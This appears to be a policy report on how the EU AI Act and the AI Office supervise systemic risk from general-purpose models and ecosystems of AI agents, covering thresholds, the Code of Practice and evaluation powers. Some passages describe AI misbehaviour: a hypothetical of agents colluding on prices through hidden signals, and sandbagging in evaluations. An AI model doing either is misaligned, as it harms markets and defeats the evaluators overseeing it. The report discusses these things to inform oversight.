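# The EU AI Office, its scientific panel and the supervision of systemic risk from AI agents

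## What is an AI agent ecosystem, and what would supervising its systemic risk involve?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU chose binding rules after most governments had responded to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines, as Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable AI models and some AI products under the Act, and its decisions are legally the Commission's. Since the Act took effect, companies have begun to sell and use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools or acting on other systems. An agent ecosystem forms when many agents, run by different organisations on different companies' models and tools, interact or share dependencies. The agents' interactions can then cause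 harm even if each agent works as its maker intended. It is unsettled whether a law that gives duties to individual companies can deal with such harm.

### Models, systems and agents

A general-purpose AI model is the trained core of a product. It can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. An AI system is a product or service built around one or more models. It has an interface and often tools, which are software functions the system can call, such as a search engine, a stock database or a payment service. For example, Anthropic's Claude is a model, and the programming assistant Claude Code is a system that Anthropic builds around it.

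Claude Code is also an agent, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the word has no legal definition. The Commission's preliminary view is that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply to agents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute, a research body, wrote for the Australian government, gives a better account of how an agent works. An agent runs a loop in which the model plans a step towards the goal, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. Further software, the scaffold, supplies the tools and often a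 memory. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. It also makes interaction matter, because when two agents observe the results of each other's actions, the behaviour of each comes to depend on the other.

EU law sorts the companies involved by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's 68 definitions, and three of them recur constantly:

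- A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.
- A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or another company's.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

One company can hold several of these roles at once, but more often the roles, and the knowledge that goes with them, are split among different companies. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that a model's capabilities, the system's design and the settings in use all shape how agents interact, and that different parties may control each one. Article 3 has no separate term for a company that only supplies a tool.

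### How one company's agent reaches another's

Engineers used to write custom code for every pair of systems they wanted to connect. Two open standards have largely removed that work.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. A company that offers a tool runs a server that lists what the tool can do. The agent's software sends the server the tool's name and the inputs, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. Under the version released in July 2026, every request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the identity of the calling application, so any copy of the server can answer it. If the tool needs something first, such as a confirmation before it deletes data, the server replies that it requires input, and the agent's software repeats the call with the answer attached. In an example from the Model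 Context Protocol (2026) project, an application that identifies itself as "my-app", version 1.0, calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters". The tool's owner cannot tell from the request which model the application uses or on whose behalf it is running.

Agent2Agent connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. The first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task to the first agent, which returns the finished work as an "artifact". No person has to arrange the handoff. Along the way, the task moves through states such as submitted, working, waiting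 for input, completed and failed. A payments add-on lets shopping and merchant agents complete purchases.

The delegating agent receives little information about its counterpart. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller gets a card, a task number and the task's current state, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This was intentional, as an early version of the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already listed cooperation without access to internal state as a goal. Companies can trade services this way without opening their systems to each other. The newer signed cards let a caller verify an agent's identity but don't reveal its inner workings.

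An agent that accepts a task through the Agent2Agent protocol will usually call tools through the Model Context Protocol to carry it out. A company can therefore depend on a tool two steps away that it has never heard of, and its competitors can depend on the same tool.

It is harder to establish how much of this is already happening. The Model Context Protocol project counts nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, but downloads measure developers' activity better than they measure agents at work. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports live use of Agent2Agent in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, says Huawei's phone assistant hands long tasks to agents inside apps. Both foundations are promoting their own standards,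 and an organisation can "support" a standard without running anything on it.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. Customer-facing agents mostly worked under tight restrictions. Agents did interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers had begun to send their own agents to companies' customer services. The consultation covered only a selection of firms, but its finding is broadly consistent with the foundations' claims, because the means of connecting agents are available almost everywhere but companies are only starting to use them deliberately with each other.

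For governance, the important thing about any link is which organisational boundary it crosses. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop all of them. In a shared environment such as a marketplace, several organisations accept common rules, but none can control the whole environment. On the open internet, there may be no common rules, and an agent may be unable to identify the other party.

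### A hospital that runs out of medicine

Suppose a hospital buys its medicines through a purchasing agent, which a start-up built on a model from a developer, lab A. The wholesaler sells through an agent that lab B built on its own model. The carrier that delivers the medicines uses an agent built on a modified open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter. All three agents call the same pricing tool, which comes from a company that makes no AI.

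One morning the tool's price for an antibiotic falls slightly. The hospital's agent has instructions not to overpay, so it cancels the order it placed an hour earlier and asks for new bids. The wholesaler's agent releases the reserved stock, consults the pricing tool and makes a new offer. The carrier's agent gives up the delivery slot and prices another. The tool treats these enquiries as a change in demand and moves its price again, so the hospital's order is again out of line with the market and its agent cancels it. The cycle repeats faster than the hospital's staff can read the logs, other orders fall into the same pattern, and deliveries stop.

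The hospital has run out of antibiotics even though every agent followed its instructions and the pricing tool calculated every price as its maker intended. This is an interaction risk, which arises from how several agents affect one another or depend on the same component, and need not be present in any single agent.

### Supervising the whole as well as the parts

Bank supervisors have long faced a similar problem. They can examine each bank separately to judge whether it is likely to fail (microprudential supervision), or examine what could bring down a large part of the financial system at once and what that would cost the economy (macroprudential supervision). Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, explained the difference by comparing the financial system to a portfolio of investments. The microprudential supervisor gives each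 investment equal and separate attention, while the macroprudential supervisor cares about the performance of the whole portfolio and therefore about which investments are likely to lose value at the same time.

Crockett, who then headed the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, also showed why the first approach can miss what the second would catch. It is sensible for a single bank to lend more cautiously in a recession. But if every bank does so, businesses run short of credit, the recession deepens and more of the banks' existing loans go bad. Crockett thought that crises come more often from many institutions being exposed to the same risk than from one institution's failure spreading to the others.

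The hospital case has both features. The three agents react to each other's reasonable decisions, and they all rely on one pricing tool. An inspector who checked each company separately might find nothing to correct. The Gradient Institute, quoted by Nugteren, makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." A shared model can have the same effect as the shared tool. Reid and colleagues warn that agents on the same base model tend to have the same blind spots, which makes them worse at catching one another's errors.

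The comparison with finance has limits. Supervisors can add up financial exposures because they are measured in money, but there is no agreed unit for how heavily one agent depends on another. Agents can also complete a harmful cycle in minutes, while financial stability committees often meet quarterly or twice a year. The term "systemic risk" also differs in meaning. In finance, it means the risk of widespread disruption to financial services with serious damage to the wider economy, while in the AI Act it has a special meaning tied to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

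### Five functions of a system-wide supervisor

After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries set up macroprudential authorities. The International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements reviewed the results in 2016. Their report, *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies*, warns that no single design suits every country, and that the evidence was still tentative because few of the new arrangements had been in place for a full financial cycle. Certain elements still recur, and this section groups them into five functions, each of which has a plausible counterpart for AI agents.

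| Function | In finance | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate covering the whole system | A central body has the task of limiting risk across the financial system | Some authority is responsible for the failure of the supply chain, whichever models the agents run on |
| Sight of links and dependencies | Authorities collect data from firms and from each other, and monitor the links between institutions | The authority knows that all three agents call one pricing tool |
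| Early warning | Several indicators, such as credit growth relative to the economy, together with stress tests | Someone notices cancellations rising at several companies, or has tested such agents together beforehand |
| Power to act on several actors at once | Rules bind many institutions, with stricter ones for those whose failure would hurt most | One decision slows rebidding at the hospital, the wholesaler and the carrier |
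| Coordination among authorities | Laws or agreements require regulators to share information | The regulators of medicines, transport and AI work from the same facts |

The mandate comes first because system-wide supervisors tend to do too little. Intervention has immediate drawbacks and uncertain benefits, and a clear objective helps parliament and the public hold an authority to account. An authority with "hard" powers can impose a measure itself or direct another regulator to do so. With intermediate powers, it can make a recommendation that the other regulator must either follow or publicly decline with reasons. With "soft" powers, it can only issue opinions and warnings. The IMF, FSB and BIS see uses for all three but doubt that soft powers are enough alone. The EU already has one body that issues such warnings, the European Systemic Risk Board, which EUR-Lex describes as responsible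 for monitoring risk across the financial system.

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* set out a somewhat different list, with five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Standard agent identities and model registries would let a supervisor see links between agents. Joint tests and incident reports would give early warning, and automated containment could act as fast as the agents do. The foundation also favours liability, insurance and procurement rules, which can discourage careless design before a supervisor steps in. It calls for collaboration among regulators and companies, but its five areas do not include a system-wide mandate or coordination among authorities. Both matter a great deal for the EU, where existing powers over AI are split among several bodies.

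### The AI Act from August 2024 to August 2026

The Act's rules began to apply in stages:

- **1 August 2024.** The Act entered into force. Under the original schedule all of its rules were to apply by 2 August 2027.
- **2 February 2025.** The bans on certain AI practices began to apply, under Article 113 of the Act.
- **2 August 2025.** Under the same article, duties began for providers of general-purpose models, along with the rules on the bodies that supervise and advise.
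- **July 2026.** The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July and published it on 24 July. The duties for high-risk AI systems, the Act's strictest product rules, now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
- **2 August 2026.** Transparency rules took effect for systems, agents included, that deal with people or generate content. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models began the same day.

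## What does the AI Act mean by systemic risk, and which models does it cover?

The AI Act's strictest duties for makers of general-purpose models apply only to models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single sentence. The July 2026 amendments did not change that sentence, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

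### The definition, clause by clause

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so an ability that counted as high-impact in 2024 may no longer count two years later. Even a serious harm seems to fall outside the definition if much weaker models could cause it just as easily.

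The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects that have already occurred or that one could reasonably expect. These effects may concern people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Finally, the sentence requires something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the downstream providers that build on it, to deployers and their customers. The wording doesn't make clear whether the risk, the impact or the negative effects must be able to spread. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show they comply with the Act, applies the condition to the impact. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues,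 2025) treats all three conditions as essential.

Under the AI Act, a supervisor looking for systemic risk has to start from what a model can do, whereas financial supervisors look for it in the links between institutions. Under the Act, links matter only as the route by which a model's effects spread.

### Is there room for interaction risk?

The hospital ran out of antibiotics because its purchasing agent cancelled orders in response to small price changes. A model far behind the frontier could do that, and so could a simple program with no AI. The shortage may have spread widely, but it is hard to call it specific to high-impact capabilities. If several wholesalers' agents instead kept prices up by exchanging hidden signals that only the most advanced models can produce and read, the risk would also arise between agents, but it would depend on frontier capabilities. There would be a much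 stronger case that it meets the definition.

The words "value chain" are a second difficulty. A flaw in lab A's model can pass down the chain to the start-up's purchasing agent and then to every hospital that uses it. The antibiotic shortage instead spread between products built on three different models, through a pricing tool whose maker sells no AI. A lawyer could reply that Article 3(65) refers to "the value chain", while other parts of the Act, such as the passage on cooperation between companies in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, refer to "the AI value chain". The broader phrase might include ordinary commercial links between a hospital, a wholesaler and a carrier. But this is a weak basis for such a large extension, and it doesn't help satisfy the capabilities condition.

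The recitals, which explain the purpose of the Act's articles, are more helpful. *Recital 110* includes "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the risks that deserve attention, as well as the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. It also treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk. But its example of interaction is a model that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure, not one agent responding to another. Recitals also only guide the interpretation of an article and cannot override its wording. When the legislators wanted to cover interaction between AI systems, they did so expressly in an article, in Article 3(13)'s definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

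The definition therefore most plausibly covers interaction risks that advanced capabilities make possible or much worse, but not failures that come from the pattern of connections alone.

The Commission has at times described the term more loosely. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, it accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". On this reading, systemic risk can depend on how developers build a model into an agent as well as on the model's raw ability. The risk must still come from an identifiable model.

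### Two routes to classification

A general-purpose model can enter the stricter category in two ways. The first, under Article 51(1)(a), is by having high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must prove this, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.

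A model is also covered if the Commission decides, under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Annex XIII lists the criteria for such a decision. Several describe how the developer built the model: its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the quality or size of its training data, the computation used, and whether it handles text, images or other material. Another covers test results for the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, scalability, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools. The remaining criteria are the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market, which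 the Commission must presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Annex XIII's criteria on users come closest to the concept of systemic risk in finance, because companies that rely on the same model are exposed to the same flaws. But the criteria count a model's customers without measuring how those customers depend on each other. Annex XIII also applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it to designate the pricing tool in the hospital case.

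*Recital 111*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but then accepts reach as an alternative ground for classification. The Commission might therefore designate a widely used model with unexceptional capabilities. Its provider would have to assess "systemic risks", but Article 3(65) restricts that term to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could therefore argue that it has few such risks to assess.

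### Working out the threshold

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a standard language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

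| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No, just under |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes, just over |

The smaller model could still reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51(2) counts cumulative training computation, so later training that teaches the model to write code or use tools can add to the total. Another 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the original run, would be enough.

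A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep learning to get more capability from the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 in August 2026. A developer could then match the older model while staying far below the threshold.

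This is partly consistent with the Act, which targets the most advanced models of the day, because a 2024-level model is no longer one of them. However, a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so now that better models exist. The threshold also covers models that the Act does not target. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, and many of their models will be well behind the frontier.

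Frontier models may be closer to the threshold than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and reports that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

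If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to shorten the list, the presumption would no longer apply to most of those Claude models. They could still qualify on their capabilities, but someone would have to demonstrate them first.

### How many models are covered?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. An official count is hard to find, so this report relies on outside estimates.

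The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it thought were below that threshold but might have reached it. It searched recent releases, leaderboards and widely downloaded models. When developers had disclosed too little for a direct calculation, it often estimated the computation from test scores. When tested on models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, could be on either side of the threshold.

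The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. The count includes models from around the world, whether or not their makers offer them in the EU, and does not show how many the Commission has been told about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

Such numbers would strain the Code of Practice. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. That looked reasonable at the time, since Epoch AI's 33 models came from twelve developers. But the drafters warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They urged the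 Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The number of providers may rise more slowly than the number of models, because a few large companies could account for much of the growth.

### What providers have to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the amount of computation used in training. The AI Office can therefore obtain figures that Epoch AI has to estimate. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

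Lab A must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII requires this information to include, where applicable, how the model interacts with outside hardware or software. The start-up that built the hospital's agent would therefore learn from lab A how to connect the model to tools. But the annex does not require lab A to explain how the model behaves when other companies' agents respond to it.

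Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. As the Future of Life Institute explains, providers of any general-purpose model released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The risk assessment must cover risks from the model's development, sale or use, including the sources of those risks. This matters for agents because a provider cannot consider only how the model behaves in a laboratory.

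### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission in another way that it complies.

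Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused because it said the Code restricted innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Counting xAI, five of the twelve developers in Epoch AI's survey have accepted that chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, ByteDance and Huawei are among those that have not. The Act still applies to their models if they offer them in the EU, but the Code's more detailed commitments don't bind these companies.

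Under the safety and security chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. Every signatory must consider four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
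- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Interaction risk is not on this list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's appendix of possible risk sources includes a model's tendency towards "colluding" with other AI models or systems and towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. It separately lists interactions with other AI models or systems, and access to tools, which can themselves be AI systems. The Code also counts a risk's ability to set off chain reactions as a contributing characteristic.

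These entries prompt an assessment but do not widen the definition of systemic risk. In the hospital case, lab A might list a medicine shortage as a possible risk to public health and note interaction with other agents as a source. It would then have to ask whether the shortage was specific to high-impact capabilities. If it concluded that a much simpler model would have caused the same shortage, it could drop the risk before the analysis and mitigation steps.

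### What mitigation does the Code require?

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code recognises risks that arise only when agents interact, but gives no guidance on how to mitigate them. They also say the Code leaves unclear whether model providers bear any responsibility for these risks, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance.

The Code partly addresses this. Its examples of safety measures include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The drafters also state that providers should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which customers may build the model, and they stress cooperation with downstream providers. They could not legally use the Code to regulate every company that operates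 an agent, because the Commission's questions and answers confine it to the duties of model providers.

Gardhouse and Oueslati's criticism goes a little too far on responsibility. If an interaction risk meets the definition of systemic risk, the provider must judge the risk acceptable before proceeding, even if another company's agent contributes to it. They are right about mitigation, because the Code lists agent-ecosystem techniques as one example among several, sets no minimum standard, and lets providers choose different safeguards. The Code also doesn't explain how two signatories should divide the work when their models are safe separately but harmful together.

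More recent guidance on responsibility has not filled that gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines who should oversee, own, monitor and independently check systemic risks, but it assigns all these roles within a single provider.

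## What can the AI Office demand, inspect and order?

Under Article 88 of the Act, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to use these powers where that would help with the regulator's own tasks.

Articles 89 to 93 and 101 set out the powers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure. It is an implementing act, a measure that sets uniform procedures for applying a law, and it entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

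The Commission published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, wanted the powers in the draft to be much narrower (*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, 2026). Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported most of the draft and wanted parts of it to go further.

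### How a case begins

The AI Office can monitor providers without suspecting a breach. Article 89 lets it take the "necessary actions" to check that they comply with the Act and with any approved code of practice they have signed. Under Commission guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. The AI Office has the same powers over both groups.

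A downstream provider can also complain about the provider of a model. The Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 89* requires the complaint to describe the facts, identify the relevant provisions and explain why the downstream provider thinks the model provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July for complaints about Articles 53 to 55, the main duties of model providers. Article 89 does not oblige the AI Office to open a case. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

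A start-up that depends on lab A's model may fear that complaining will lead to higher prices, worse access or the loss of its contract. Uuk therefore wanted the regulation to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final text protects confidential information in general but does not mention complainants' identities. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones through this channel. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

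A case can also start with a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation required under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also request information that the scientific panel needs for its work, if the panel gives good reasons. Every request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

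The Commission can request information without evidence of a breach. The main limit is the purpose of the request. The Commission could ask lab A how it tested its model and what risks it found. If it wanted records of how the hospital's agent dealt with the wholesaler's agent, it would have to explain how those records are relevant to lab A's own compliance, and lab A might not have them.

The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request for information, demands access to a model or requests corrective measures. These talks are optional, but an invitation to them restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

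### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model, but must consult the AI Board first. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this either to check a provider's compliance when information requests have proved insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the stricter category.

The Act allows the second kind of evaluation "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, so the AI Office can also start one on its own initiative. Christoph describes it more narrowly, as a response to an alert.

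Article 92 provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which customers' software normally uses a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The procedural regulation is much more specific. The Commission can demand:

- the source code and the model's weights (its trained parameters);
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
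- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission's decision must specify the form of access and the deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which would prevent a provider from complying by offering a connection too slow for large-scale testing.

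Uuk explains why evaluators need more than API access. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance in a test). Evaluators who see only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether it is incapable of a task or holding back.

Uuk also wanted a guarantee that evaluators could test a model with and without its safeguards. Testing the released version shows what risk remains, while testing without safeguards shows what the model is capable of. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards, but it probably covers them if the provider's employees can use them. It is less clear whether the text covers a model that has not been released in any version, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping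 before they are placed on the market.

CCIA Europe called the proposed access unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted evaluators to use APIs where possible, with deeper access only as a last resort. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association whose comments PPC Land reported, objected that a standard based on employees' access would vary from company to company. It proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final regulation partly meets this request, since access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". But it also states that access is not limited to what employees have, which is the open-ended reading CCIA Europe had feared.

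### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

This power protects the test because, as Uuk points out, a provider that could see the evaluators' questions might work out what they were looking for and adjust the model before they finished. CCIA Europe replied that logs are also a security tool. Without records of who has used the system, providers would find it harder to detect an intruder and so to meet Article 55's cybersecurity duty. Data protection or financial regulators may also expect a company to keep such records. CCIA Europe suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled testing environments instead.

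Both concerns are reasonable, and they are most serious when evaluators have access to the weights, because a thief could use a stolen copy without the provider's safeguards. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging, but the final text lets it order them only to "disable" it. A provider could therefore leave its logging software in place and switch it back on after the evaluation, but there would still be no record of what happened during the evaluation. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead.

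### Who carries out the evaluation?

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally selects them after a public call for expressions of interest, and it may keep a standing list of suitable people. It can also use an EU public procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel. It argued that the Act does not task the panel with evaluating models, and that experts who had raised an alarm might not be impartial when they investigated it. The first argument is weak, because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "including from the scientific panel". The second is stronger, because an expert who voted for an alert could later help decide whether it was justified, and the Act does not rule this out.

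When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; previous evaluations for the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk thought the draft was too weak. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years at its experts' employment in the pharmaceutical industry, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. Uuk accepted that AI has fewer qualified evaluators, and proposed lenient transitional rules until August 2028 for people coming from industry. But he wanted experts to have no current ties to providers, and to wait 12 months after an evaluation before working for a provider.

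The final regulation contains neither rule. It does require experts to declare their interests, as Uuk had asked, and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. It also lets providers submit reasoned objections to an expert, which meets part of CCIA Europe's request. If an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, the Commission may, but need not, end the appointment.

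### Commitments, corrections and withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission can ask a provider to do "where necessary and appropriate":

- **Comply with Articles 53 and 54.** Article 53 contains the basic duties, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative.
- **Reduce a systemic risk.** An evaluation must first have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
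- **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** The text sets no further condition for this, although it is the most drastic measure.

Article 93 calls all of these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

The first item in Article 93 does not cover Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose a lab fails to report a serious incident. The Commission can fine the lab for breaking the Act, but it cannot use the simplest power in Article 93 to make the lab report. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or rely on its power to restrict or withdraw the model. Summaries that describe Article 93 as a general power to enforce providers' obligations, including Christoph's, omit this gap.

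A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the commitments address a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can promise to change their behaviour and so end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

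If the provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. But Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to show that the conduct also infringed the Act. The July 2026 amendments expressly allow fines for broken commitments in the AI Office's cases about certain AI systems.

### Can the Commission act before it opens proceedings?

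Article 5(3), on interim measures, is the most disputed part of the regulation. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to act, and can keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

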